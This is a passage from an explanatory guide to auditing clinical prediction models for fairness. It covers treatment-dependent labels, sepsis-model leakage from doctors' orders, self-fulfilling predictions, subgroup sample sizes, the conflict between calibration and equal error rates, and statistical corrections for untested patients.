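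They applied the method to six models that predict death after a heart attack, using data from the GUSTO-I trial. The models' performance consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. But the method is designed to remove the effect of treatment, so an auditor can't use these results to judge how inaccurate an ordinary comparison would have been.

In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) report what they call counterfactual error rates by race and gender. One of their models predicts strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which doctors often prescribe blood thinners to prevent strokes. The gap in sensitivity was 2 percentage points by race and 3 by gender, but 9 across combinations of the two.

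The researchers then randomly reassigned people to groups and found that most gaps were no larger than those produced by random reassignment. This is a useful check on chance, but it can't measure how many strokes blood thinners prevented in each group. *FairLogue* (2026) describes a component of their software that works with outcomes both with and without treatment, which could support such an analysis.

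### When the treatment is the label

Some models predict what doctors will do, such as operate, prescribe a drug or move a patient to intensive care. Schubert and colleagues' electrocardiogram models, for example, predicted stents and bypass surgery. These labels are easy to extract and reflect a doctor's judgement that the patient was seriously ill, but they also reflect who gets treated.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients in each group become critically ill, and doctors move 90 of them to intensive care in group A but only 60 in group B. The recorded rates of transfer to intensive care are 9% and 6%. Less treatment makes group B look healthier here, whereas in the heart attack example it made B look riskier. An auditor who knows only that doctors undertreat a group therefore can't tell which way its scores are wrong.

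Adding deaths to the label helps somewhat. If half of the critically ill patients who stay on the ward die there, a label of "intensive care or death" gives 9.5% for group A and 8% for group B, which halves the gap. The remaining gap comes from patients who needed intensive care, didn't get it and survived.

An auditor can also compare how ill patients in each group were just before transfer. If group B's patients had much worse vital signs, doctors may have waited longer to transfer them. But as with the share of positive tests, average severity among transferred patients can differ between groups even when doctors apply the same threshold to both.

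### Signs of treatment in the inputs

A model can also appear to predict an illness when it is really detecting that a doctor has already noticed it. In the pneumonia data, patients with no result for one common blood test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors skip that test in people who look well. In a sepsis model, an order for antibiotics is a much stronger sign of what the doctor suspects.

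Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

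For each stay, the researchers took the highest score up to a cut-off time. They moved the cut-off progressively earlier while keeping the hospital's alert threshold of 6 out of 100.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

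Before treatment began, the model's alerts were no better at identifying sepsis than picking patients at random. About 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so a random pick would have been right about 5% of the time.

The lack of early data explains part of the drop. The typical sepsis patient had 22 lab and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. The researchers built a simple model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall, from 0.62 to 0.47, suggests it also relied on doctors' orders. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUC, because the typical sepsis patient met the criteria after 5 hours, which left little time to reach a high score, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for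 86 hours.

Measuring an alert's lead time from the moment a patient meets the sepsis criteria can make a late alert look early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. An alert 3 hours before the patient met those criteria would have come 4 hours after the clinicians' average treatment time.

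Kamran and colleagues compared time points rather than patient groups, but their finding also matters for fairness audits. If doctors recognise sepsis quickly in group A and slowly in group B, antibiotic orders raise group A's scores well before the sepsis label. The model then looks better for group A, although its alerts add nothing to what doctors already know. In group B, where an early warning would be most useful, the scores stay low until a doctor acts.

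An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison between groups using only scores from before the first sign of treatment. The Michigan data included 585 sepsis cases among Black patients, which is enough to estimate an AUC fairly precisely. The newer version of the Epic model still uses medications as inputs, so it needs the same check.

### Outcomes that only treated patients have

Some outcomes, such as survival after a transplant or response to a drug, exist only for patients who received the treatment. Untreated patients have no label for these outcomes, and further testing can't supply one.

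Models trained on such outcomes are common, and their developers often want to use them to choose whom to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, but the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

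Selecting patients for treatment can hide a difference in recorded outcomes between groups or create one. Suppose each group has 100 robust patients, 5% of whom would die after an operation, and 100 frail ones, 25% of whom would. The record doesn't show who is frail. Surgeons operate on everybody in group A but only on the robust patients in group B. Recorded mortality is 15% in group A and 5% in group B, although it would be 15% in both if everyone had the operation. If a hospital offered more operations to group B because of its good results, the additional patients would be frail and have a 25% risk of death. If surgeons had instead accepted only group B's frail patients, recorded mortality would be 25%, which would overstate the operation's risk for the group as a whole.

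Researchers have started to assess fairness in models that predict outcomes among treated patients. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* examines a model that predicts survival after removal of the bladder, and *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* examines models that predict who stays on medication for opioid addiction. Equal error rates among treated patients are good evidence of fairness if a hospital will use the model to plan their follow-up care, but weak evidence if it will use the model to decide whom to treat.

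Sometimes predicting a different outcome solves the problem. For liver transplants, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests predicting how long a patient would live without a transplant and giving priority to those who would die soonest. Earlier work on the child welfare hotline had predicted whether social workers would remove a child from home, which can happen only after an investigation. Coston and colleagues instead predicted repeat calls because those can happen whether or not a call is investigated.

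### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once a hospital acts on a model's scores, those scores change who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for the patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

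In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 50% chance with radiotherapy or 30% without it. While everybody gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. After the hospital starts using the model, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy, their survival falls to 30%, and the AUC rises to 0.70. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because losing radiotherapy lowered survival in the group that already had the worse prognosis.

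A useful model can appear to be failing. Suppose that, before any treatment, half of a hospital's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and half have a 10% risk. The hospital then uses a model to find the high-risk patients and gives them a drug that halves their risk. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the drug has brought the two groups' risks closer together.

Calibration is no more reliable a guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either the model changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that treated everyone or no one before using the model. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the examples are enough to show that stable performance doesn't establish that a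 model is safe.

Which group is harmed depends on whether the hospital treats low-risk or high-risk patients. In the heart attack example, the recorded risks were 12% for group A and 16% for group B, and a model that could tell the groups apart would learn those figures. If the drug is scarce and the hospital gives it only to patients with a predicted risk below 15%, everyone in group A gets it and nobody in group B does. Group A's rate then falls to 10% and group B's rises to 20%, which seems to confirm that group B had the worse outlook. If the hospital instead treats only patients above 15%, only group B gets the drug, and group A's rate rises to 20%. Neither policy reflects need, because the two groups' untreated risks were equal.

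*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, reports that self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions have affected survival, and warns that such predictions can entrench bias against marginalised groups. To test whether a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. An auditor would want those outcomes for each group separately, because a model can improve the average outcome while one group loses an effective treatment.

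## Comparing error rates between groups

After establishing what the label measures and which patients have one, the auditor compares the model's errors between groups. Most published fairness audits consist almost entirely of this comparison. The auditor has to choose the groups, the alert threshold, the error measures and a minimum group size, and any of these choices can change the result.

### Groups, thresholds and measures

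Auditors usually compare groups by one attribute at a time, such as race or sex, which can hide disparities between groups defined by a combination of attributes. For example, a model might catch 80% of ill White men and Black women but only 60% of ill White women and Black men. If the four groups have equal numbers of ill patients, sensitivity is 70% for each race and each sex, so neither comparison shows a gap. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) warn in *FairSelect* that audits of single attributes can underestimate disparities. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict death in intensive care, and report that conclusions about fairness can depend strongly on both the measure and how finely the auditor divides the patients.

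Dividing patients into finer groups makes each group smaller, and auditors often drop the smallest. The data behind the opioid treatment models in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* had nine racial categories, but the researchers compared only White and Black patients because many of the other categories had too few people. An auditor who drops groups should list them, because nobody has checked how well the model works for them.

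Error rates should be compared at the threshold the hospital uses, because rates measured at 50% are of little use to a hospital that acts at 15%. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive care study that used a threshold of 50% for demonstration.

Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers, but only 19 of the measures were designed for health care. They recommend comparing the AUC between groups as long as the auditor also checks calibration with a separate plot for each group. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are useful if the threshold makes clinical sense and the auditor reports both. They advise against merging these two rates into a single "equalised odds" figure, because it isn't clear how to combine them. They also advise against comparing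 overall accuracy, which treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad.

Another measure they recommend is net benefit, which weighs the ill patients a model catches against its false alarms:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w.

Here w is the odds at the alert threshold. A doctor who acts at a 20% risk accepts four false alarms for each ill patient caught, so w is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In the first section's example, the model caught 80 ill patients per 1,000 in group A with 120 false alarms, and 60 in group B with 90. The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.120 × 0.25 = 0.050 for group A and 0.060 − 0.090 × 0.25 = 0.0375 for group B. The alerts are therefore worth as much as catching, with no false alarms, 50 ill patients per 1,000 in group A and about 38 in group B.

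Net benefit tends to be lower in groups where the disease is rarer, even if the model works equally well there. In a diabetes example that Matos and colleagues describe, adding ethnicity to a model improved net benefit for Asian and Black people.

### How many patients are enough

*P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns of critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model caught 83% of deteriorations among White patients and 57% among Black patients. The difference had a p-value of 0.07, and the researchers concluded that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". That conclusion doesn't follow, because the interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81% and, given both groups' intervals, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about 50 percentage points.

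An audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small for a disparity to show up. *KAISEN* (2026) points out that the printed output looks the same in all three cases.

Audits often set low minimum group sizes. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates only in groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative outcomes. But if a model identifies 24 of 30 ill patients, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 63% to 90%. An auditor needs about 290 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false negative rates of 20% and 30%. If 5% of patients are ill, each group needs about 5,900 patients.

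An auditor can also calculate in advance how large a disparity must be for a test to detect it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does this for the share of a group that a model doesn't flag, and the same method works for the share of ill patients a model misses. If a model misses 20% of ill patients overall, a group with 10 ill patients would show a significantly higher rate (at the 5% level, one-sided) only if the model missed at least five of them. In a group with 30 ill patients, it would have to miss at least 11.

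Repeat visits make a sample look bigger than it is. *Same Model, Different People* compares groups with 43 and 31 readmissions, which came from only 38 and 24 patients. The auditor should therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling patients instead of visits.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. Even if the model's true error rates are the same in every group, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

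The audit report should include the interval alongside any pass or fail verdict. *Same Model, Different People* also tests whether verdicts change when the same model runs under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the pass mark changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Even with perfect labels and millions of patients, a model usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. If the base rate (the share of patients who are ill) differs between two groups, a model generally can't be calibrated in both and have equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of this for risk scores, and Chouldechova proved one for yes-or-no flags.

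The version for flags is simple bookkeeping. Let p be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate, and PPV the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who are ill. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of all patients. For each of these it raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, which all fall on the healthy share, 1 − p. So

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

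If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 40% and an FNR of 20%, the false positive rate is 13% in a group where 10% are ill and 30% in a group where 20% are ill. The difference is small if the base rates are close. With 10% and 11% ill, the false positive rates are 13% and 15%.

For scores, calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate. If ill patients have an average score of s₁ and healthy patients s₀, then

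p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, so s₀ = (1 − s₁) × p/(1 − p).

Two groups with the same s₁ and different base rates must have different values of s₀, unless s₁ is 1. In that case, every ill patient gets a score of 100% and every healthy patient gets 0%.

### Equal error rates or one threshold

An auditor therefore has to decide which measure matters more. The case for equal error rates starts with patients' interests. An ill person wants the model to detect their illness, a healthy person wants to avoid a false alarm, and the chance of either outcome shouldn't depend on race. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* compares false positive rates to keep the models from labeling one group's patients high-risk too often.

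The argument for a single threshold is that if a test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%, the hospital should offer it to everyone above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the survey data described earlier to show the downside of equalizing error rates in diabetes screening. With that threshold and a model that includes race and ethnicity, screening would miss 1.7% of White people with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian people with diabetes.

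A clinic would have to screen White patients above a 0.9% risk and Asian patients above a 2.5% risk to bring both figures to 0.7%. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then go without a test expected to help, while a White patient with a 1% risk would get one expected to do more harm than good. The original gap exists because more White people with diabetes have a low predicted risk. This is the same infra-marginality problem that affects the share of positive tests.

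The single threshold has a weakness, because a model can be calibrated and still be useless for one group. Suppose 10% of group B is ill and the model has no useful information about anyone in the group, so it gives them all a score of 10%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 15%, the model flags nobody in group B and misses every ill patient. Comparing false negative rates would reveal this problem, which a check of calibration alone would miss.

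A single threshold is usually the better rule for making decisions, and a gap in error rates is a good reason to look for missing or poor data on one group. I would not require equality on either measure. Matos and colleagues suggest a minimum acceptable performance for every group, which avoids making a model worse for one group just to match another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that when places are scarce, no single trade-off between total benefit and how it is shared is correct.

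The argument for one threshold also depends on the label. The diabetes survey tested everyone, but hospitals don't. If doctors find all the disease in group A and half of it in group B, a hospital that acts at a recorded risk of 10% will act for patients in group B only when their true risk reaches 20%.

### Equal sensitivity on record

Equal measured error rates can also hide a disparity when the label is faulty. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 sick patients, of whom doctors have diagnosed 90 in group A and 60 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the undiagnosed ones. An audit that uses diagnosis as the label would find that the model catches 80% of sick patients in each group, but it actually catches 74% in group A and 56% in group B.

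| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 72 | 48 |
| Undiagnosed and flagged | 2 | 8 |
| Sensitivity on record | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 74% | 56% |

The audit reports a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, but the model actually catches 74 of the 100 sick patients in group A and 56 in group B.

Other measures wouldn't necessarily alert the auditor. If each group also has 900 healthy patients and the model flags 90 of them, the recorded false positive rate is 10.1% in group A and 10.4% in group B. The positive predictive value differs more, at 44% and 33%. But the recorded base rates are 9% and 6%, even though the true rate is 10% in both groups. An auditor who knows the incompatibility result would expect recorded base rates that differ to produce a gap in positive predictive value, and could dismiss it.

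The true gap in sensitivity is the difference in diagnosis rates between the groups multiplied by the difference in how often the model flags diagnosed and undiagnosed cases, or 30% × 60% = 18 percentage points. The gap would disappear if doctors diagnosed the same share of cases in both groups, or if the model flagged undiagnosed cases as often as diagnosed ones. A model trained on diagnoses is unlikely to flag both equally often, because it learns what diagnosed patients look like.

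An auditor rarely knows how many sick patients have no diagnosis, let alone how many of them the model flags, but can try several values. With the diagnosis rates above, the results are:

| Share of undiagnosed patients flagged | True sensitivity, group A | True sensitivity, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 48% |
| 20% | 74% | 56% |
| 50% | 77% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

Matos and colleagues warn that any measure that uses the label treats existing patterns of care as the standard. If the labels reflect unequal access, they suggest measures that don't use the label, such as the share of each group that the model flags. In the example, the model flags 16.4% of group A and 14.6% of group B. A raw difference could also reflect a real difference in risk, so they prefer to compare patients who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their other illnesses. The auditor then has to ask whether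 doctors recorded those illnesses equally well in both groups.

### A higher AUC in Black patients

Even when labels are accurate, comparing AUCs between groups can mislead, because the AUC also depends on how much risk varies within each group. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in two groups, and 22.5% of patients in each are ill. In the first group, half the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 40% risk. In the second, half have a 15% risk and half have a 30% risk. The AUC is 0.75 in the first group and 0.61 in the second, because patients are easier to rank when their risks differ more.

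This appears to have affected a model that predicts which surgical patients at the University of Michigan will keep using opioids. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) started from the finding that the model's AUC was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients. This was surprising because models usually do worse in groups with little data, and Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 people in the study.

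A second model, for patients who hadn't recently taken opioids, had an AUC of 0.71 in Black patients and 0.59 in White patients. This comparison included fewer patients, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

The researchers then matched each Black patient in the test data to the one or two most similar White patients. They measured similarity with a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient is Black given gender and the predictors from both models. They didn't match on the outcome. If the AUC gap came from differences in gender or the predictors, it should shrink in the matched sample.

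| White patients compared | AUC, White patients | AUC, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) |
| One match per Black patient | 0.88 (0.83–0.94) | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) |
| Two matches per Black patient | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) |

The gap shrank from about 0.07 to between 0.04 and 0.05, so more than half of it remained. It was no longer statistically significant, but partly because matching discarded most of the White patients, which widened the confidence intervals. The same pattern appeared in the second model and in models that the researchers retrained on matched data.

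Matching therefore suggests that differences in recorded characteristics account for some of the gap. Black patients in the study varied more in predicted risk, other illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage. Ladhania and colleagues go further and interpret the result as a sign of upstream bias, which enters the data before anyone trains a model, for example through unequal care. They conclude that a high AUC in a minority group isn't necessarily reassuring.

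The conclusion is right, but matching can't establish the cause. Black patients might vary more because of unequal care, or because of who has surgery at this hospital. Matching also doesn't test the labels. A patient counts as a persistent user after filling opioid prescriptions both around the time of surgery and three to six months after discharge, so the label depends on a doctor prescribing the drugs. Ladhania and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients have worse access to opioids. If doctors refuse some Black patients a prescription that they would give to similar White patients, matching doesn't correct those patients' labels. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out label noise or differences in measurement.

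They advise accompanying any comparison of AUCs with a matched analysis. This is sensible if the auditor treats the matched analysis as a check on the mix of patients and uses other methods to check the labels.

### Which differences to expect

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show more generally, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups if the groups differ in their features or their risk. Unequal performance is therefore weak evidence of a bad model, as equal performance is of a fair one. Neher and Wolfson add that whether a difference is unfair depends on its size, how the hospital uses the model and whom it affects.

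The researchers recommend reporting a weighted comparison alongside the ordinary one. The auditor weights the whole population to match one group on some characteristic, then compares the model's performance in the weighted population with that in the group.

For example, a model might catch 90% of ill patients with severe symptoms and 50% of those with mild ones, regardless of group. If 80% of ill patients in group A have severe symptoms but only 40% in group B do, sensitivity is 82% in A and 66% in B. Sensitivity for the whole population, weighted to match group B's mix of symptoms, is also 66%, so the difference in mix explains the whole gap. The model still misses about a third of group B's ill patients, which the hospital may want to address.

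The choice of characteristic determines what the comparison can reveal:

| Population weighted to match the group on | What a remaining difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The model's inputs | The same inputs go with different recorded risks in different groups |
| The recorded outcome | The groups differ in more than how common the outcome is |
| The model's score | The same score goes with different recorded risks |

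The first row assumes that the model doesn't use group membership as an input. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a weighted comparison can make a poor model look fine. A model that doesn't use important symptoms might predict poorly for everyone who has them, and weighting on symptoms would then hide a gap between groups that a better model could have narrowed.

They tested the approach on simulated data and on US census data. Differences in features generally didn't explain the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for models predicting who had public health insurance, but they explained more of the gaps for models predicting income. These results show how the method behaves, but not what a hospital would find, because neither task is clinical.

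Missing outcomes are a harder problem. If only a patient's features, or only their group, affect who gets into the data, the best model that uses both features and group remains calibrated for everyone. Calibration is no longer guaranteed if illness itself also affects who gets in, as happens when a doctor orders a test because of signs that nobody recorded. Both the ordinary and the weighted comparison may then be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how doctors chose whom to test.

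### Errors among similar patients

A model's predictions can be worse for one group than for another for two reasons. The group may have a larger share of patients of a kind for whom the model predicts poorly in every group, or the model may predict less accurately for its members than for similar patients in another group. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) presents an audit designed to separate the two.

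The auditor first sorts patients into "pockets" that are similar in the features that predict the outcome. To do this, the auditor trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and treats two patients as similar if many trees put them in the same final branch. A second, simpler method weights each feature by how strongly it predicts the outcome in a linear model. Neither method uses the patient's group or the audited model's errors. The auditor forms the pockets on one set of patients and tests them on another.

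Two quantities are then estimated in each pocket. If f is the prediction and Y the outcome, they are

μ = E(f − Y) and δ = E(f − Y | group B) − E(f − Y | group A).

For each pocket of patients, the audit estimates the model's average error, which is positive if its predictions are too high on average, and the difference in that error between the groups. The intervals around these estimates are wide enough to allow for testing many pockets at once. The audit lists any pocket with too few patients as untested.

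The researchers applied this to synthetic data based on the care-management algorithm that predicted cost. They converted its score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Overall, the average prediction of 1.35 conditions was close to the observed average of 1.36. But the prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions among patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the total. It was too high by 0.19 to 0.72 conditions in the four healthier subgroups.

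Both explanations for the racial gap applied. The high blood pressure pocket, where the score was too low for everyone, held 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Within that pocket, the score also underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibrating the pocket as a whole would fix only the first problem. A model that the researchers trained to predict conditions instead of cost had no detectable racial gap in any pocket, although a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained.

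The intensive care example used APACHE IVa, a score that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital. In 20,923 stays at 40 US hospitals, it predicted a death rate of 11.0%, but the observed rate was 8.1%.

| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% |

The low-risk result is the most secure. The researchers added this analysis after examining the data. Their simulations also suggest that a stricter test may be necessary, and the error among ventilated patients would no longer be significant under that test.

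The researchers found no gap between Black and White patients, but only two pockets had enough data for that comparison. They couldn't compare Hispanic and White patients because most of the Hispanic patients were treated at too few hospitals. An auditor at a single hospital would probably face similar limits when the outcome is rare.

In simulations with an error planted for one group, the method located the error better than the best alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse at finding errors that affected everyone and were unrelated to the outcome's main predictors. It also misses errors that cancel each other out within a subgroup.

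The method also compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which is a more important limitation when labels are selective. If doctors diagnose 90% of sick patients in one group and 60% in the other, as in the earlier example, a model that has learned those rates will have no measured error in any subgroup.

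## Estimating errors in untested patients when the record explains who was tested

Error rates calculated from recorded outcomes leave out ill patients who were never tested. If the record contains everything that influenced who got a test, an auditor can estimate how many such patients there are and how many the model missed. This invented example has two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
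|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged and tested | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and positive | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Not flagged but tested | 80 | 20 |
| Not flagged but positive | 4 | 1 |

Doctors ordered only a quarter as many tests on unflagged patients in group B as in group A. In both groups, 5% of those tests came back positive, so doctors found fewer of the model's misses in group B. This makes the model seem to work better for group B, where it flagged 40 of the 41 ill patients who were tested (98%), than for group A, where it flagged 40 of 44 (91%).

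### What the estimates assume

Let T again be 1 for tested patients and Y be 1 for ill ones. Selection on observables means that, among patients in group a with the same recorded features x, testing is unrelated to illness:

P(Y = 1 | x, a, T = 1) = P(Y = 1 | x, a, T = 0).

When the record explains who was tested, an auditor can estimate the risk of untested patients from tested patients with similar records. The features used for this have to include whatever doctors acted on when deciding whom to test, such as the main complaint or the triage score. The model's inputs alone weren't enough in the simulation by Schubert and colleagues.

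The estimates also need positivity, meaning every kind of patient had some chance of being tested (P(T = 1 | x, a) > 0). If doctors never test young women with mild symptoms, the record can't show how many of them are ill. The auditor should then either exclude them from the estimate and report the exclusion, or calculate worst-case bounds.

Some patients can have almost no chance of being tested. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 403 men who had three screening tests for prostate cancer. Of the 221 who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The standard correction applies his result to the other 220. Day and colleagues recommend taking biopsies from a random share of men with negative results.

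As Ulichney and Coston point out, the data can partly reveal a failure of positivity but can't directly test selection on observables.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes derived their correction for verification bias from Bayes' rule. Let F be 1 if the model flags the patient. Sensitivity is then

P(F = 1 | Y = 1) = P(F = 1) P(Y = 1 | F = 1) / [P(F = 1) P(Y = 1 | F = 1) + P(F = 0) P(Y = 1 | F = 0)].

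The auditor knows how many patients the model flagged but not how many flagged or unflagged patients are ill. If testing depends only on the flag, the share of tested flagged patients who are positive estimates the share of all flagged patients who are ill, and the same holds for unflagged patients. In group A, this gives 200 × 40/100 = 80 ill patients among the flagged and 800 × 4/80 = 40 among the unflagged. Group B also has an estimated 80 ill patients among the flagged and 800 × 1/20 = 40 among the unflagged. Corrected sensitivity is therefore 80/120, or 67%, in both groups.

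The false positive rate changes even more. Among tested patients it is 44% in group A and 76% in group B, but the corrected rate is 14% in both. The positive predictive value needs no correction here because it is calculated only among flagged patients. It is 40% with or without the untested patients.

If doctors also considered something other than the flag when deciding whom to test, the auditor has to make the calculation separately for each kind of patient. Suppose 100 of group A's 800 unflagged patients had chest pain. Doctors tested 40 of them and found three ill, and tested 40 of the other 700 and found one ill. The auditor now estimates that 100 × 3/40 + 700 × 1/40 = 25 of the unflagged patients were ill, instead of 40, and sensitivity rises to 80/105, or 76%. The simpler calculation overstated the number of misses because doctors had tested the riskier patients more often.

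*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the correction to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them had an angiogram, the reference test for blocked arteries. Doctors sent 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan for one, but only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative scan. Sensitivity was 97.5% among patients who had the angiogram and 82% after correction, while specificity rose from 14% to 59%. Taking age into account raised the sensitivity estimate to 84%. A method that assumes disease itself can influence who gets an angiogram gave 71%, so the estimate depends on what is assumed about how patients were selected for testing.

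### Inverse probability weighting

With dozens of recorded features, most combinations contain too few tested patients for separate calculations. Inverse probability weighting instead uses a model of who gets tested. Let e(x) be the estimated chance that a patient with features x gets a test. Each tested patient counts as 1/e(x) patients, so the estimate of sensitivity is

Σ F T Y / e(x) ÷ Σ T Y / e(x),

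where the sums run over all patients in the group. It works because, under selection on observables, the average of T × Y among patients with features x is e(x) × P(Y = 1 | x). Dividing by e(x) leaves the true risk.

In the example, half of the flagged patients were tested, so each tested patient counts as two. Among unflagged patients, each tested patient counts as 10 in group A and as 40 in group B. The four unflagged positives in group A therefore represent 40 ill patients, as does the single one in group B, and sensitivity is again 67%. The two methods always agree when the testing model contains only the flag.

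Large weights make the estimate less precise. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, group A's 180 tested patients give about as much precision as 119 equally weighted patients, and group B's 120 give only about as much as 31.

### The doubly robust estimator

The weighted estimate is wrong if the testing model is wrong. An auditor could instead train a model on tested patients to predict illness, then use its predictions for everyone, but that estimate is wrong if the illness model is. The doubly robust estimator combines the two. If m(x) is the predicted risk of illness, it assigns each patient the value

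D = m(x) + (T / e(x)) × (Y − m(x)),

and estimates sensitivity as ΣFD / ΣD. The false positive rate is ΣF(1 − D) / Σ(1 − D).

The prediction m(x) fills in an outcome for everybody, tested or not. The other term uses tested patients to measure how far the predictions are off, and weights those errors up to the whole group. If the illness model is right, its errors among tested patients average out to zero, so wrong weights do no harm. If the testing model is right, the weighted errors show how far off the predictions are across the whole group, and adding them back cancels the mistake. For patients with features x, the remaining error is on average

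(m(x) − true risk) × (1 − true chance of a test / e(x)),

which is zero if either part is zero.

The table shows this for group A's 800 unflagged patients. The wrong illness model predicts a risk of 2% instead of 5%, and the wrong testing model puts the chance of a test at 20% instead of 10%.

| Illness model | Testing model | Estimated ill, not flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 + 10 × (4 − 4) = 40 | 67% |
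| Wrong | Right | 16 + 10 × (4 − 1.6) = 40 | 67% |
| Right | Wrong | 40 + 5 × (4 − 4) = 40 | 67% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 + 5 × (4 − 1.6) = 28 | 74% |

"Right" here means right given the recorded features. If doctors acted on information that nobody recorded, both models lack it, and the estimator cannot correct for its effect.

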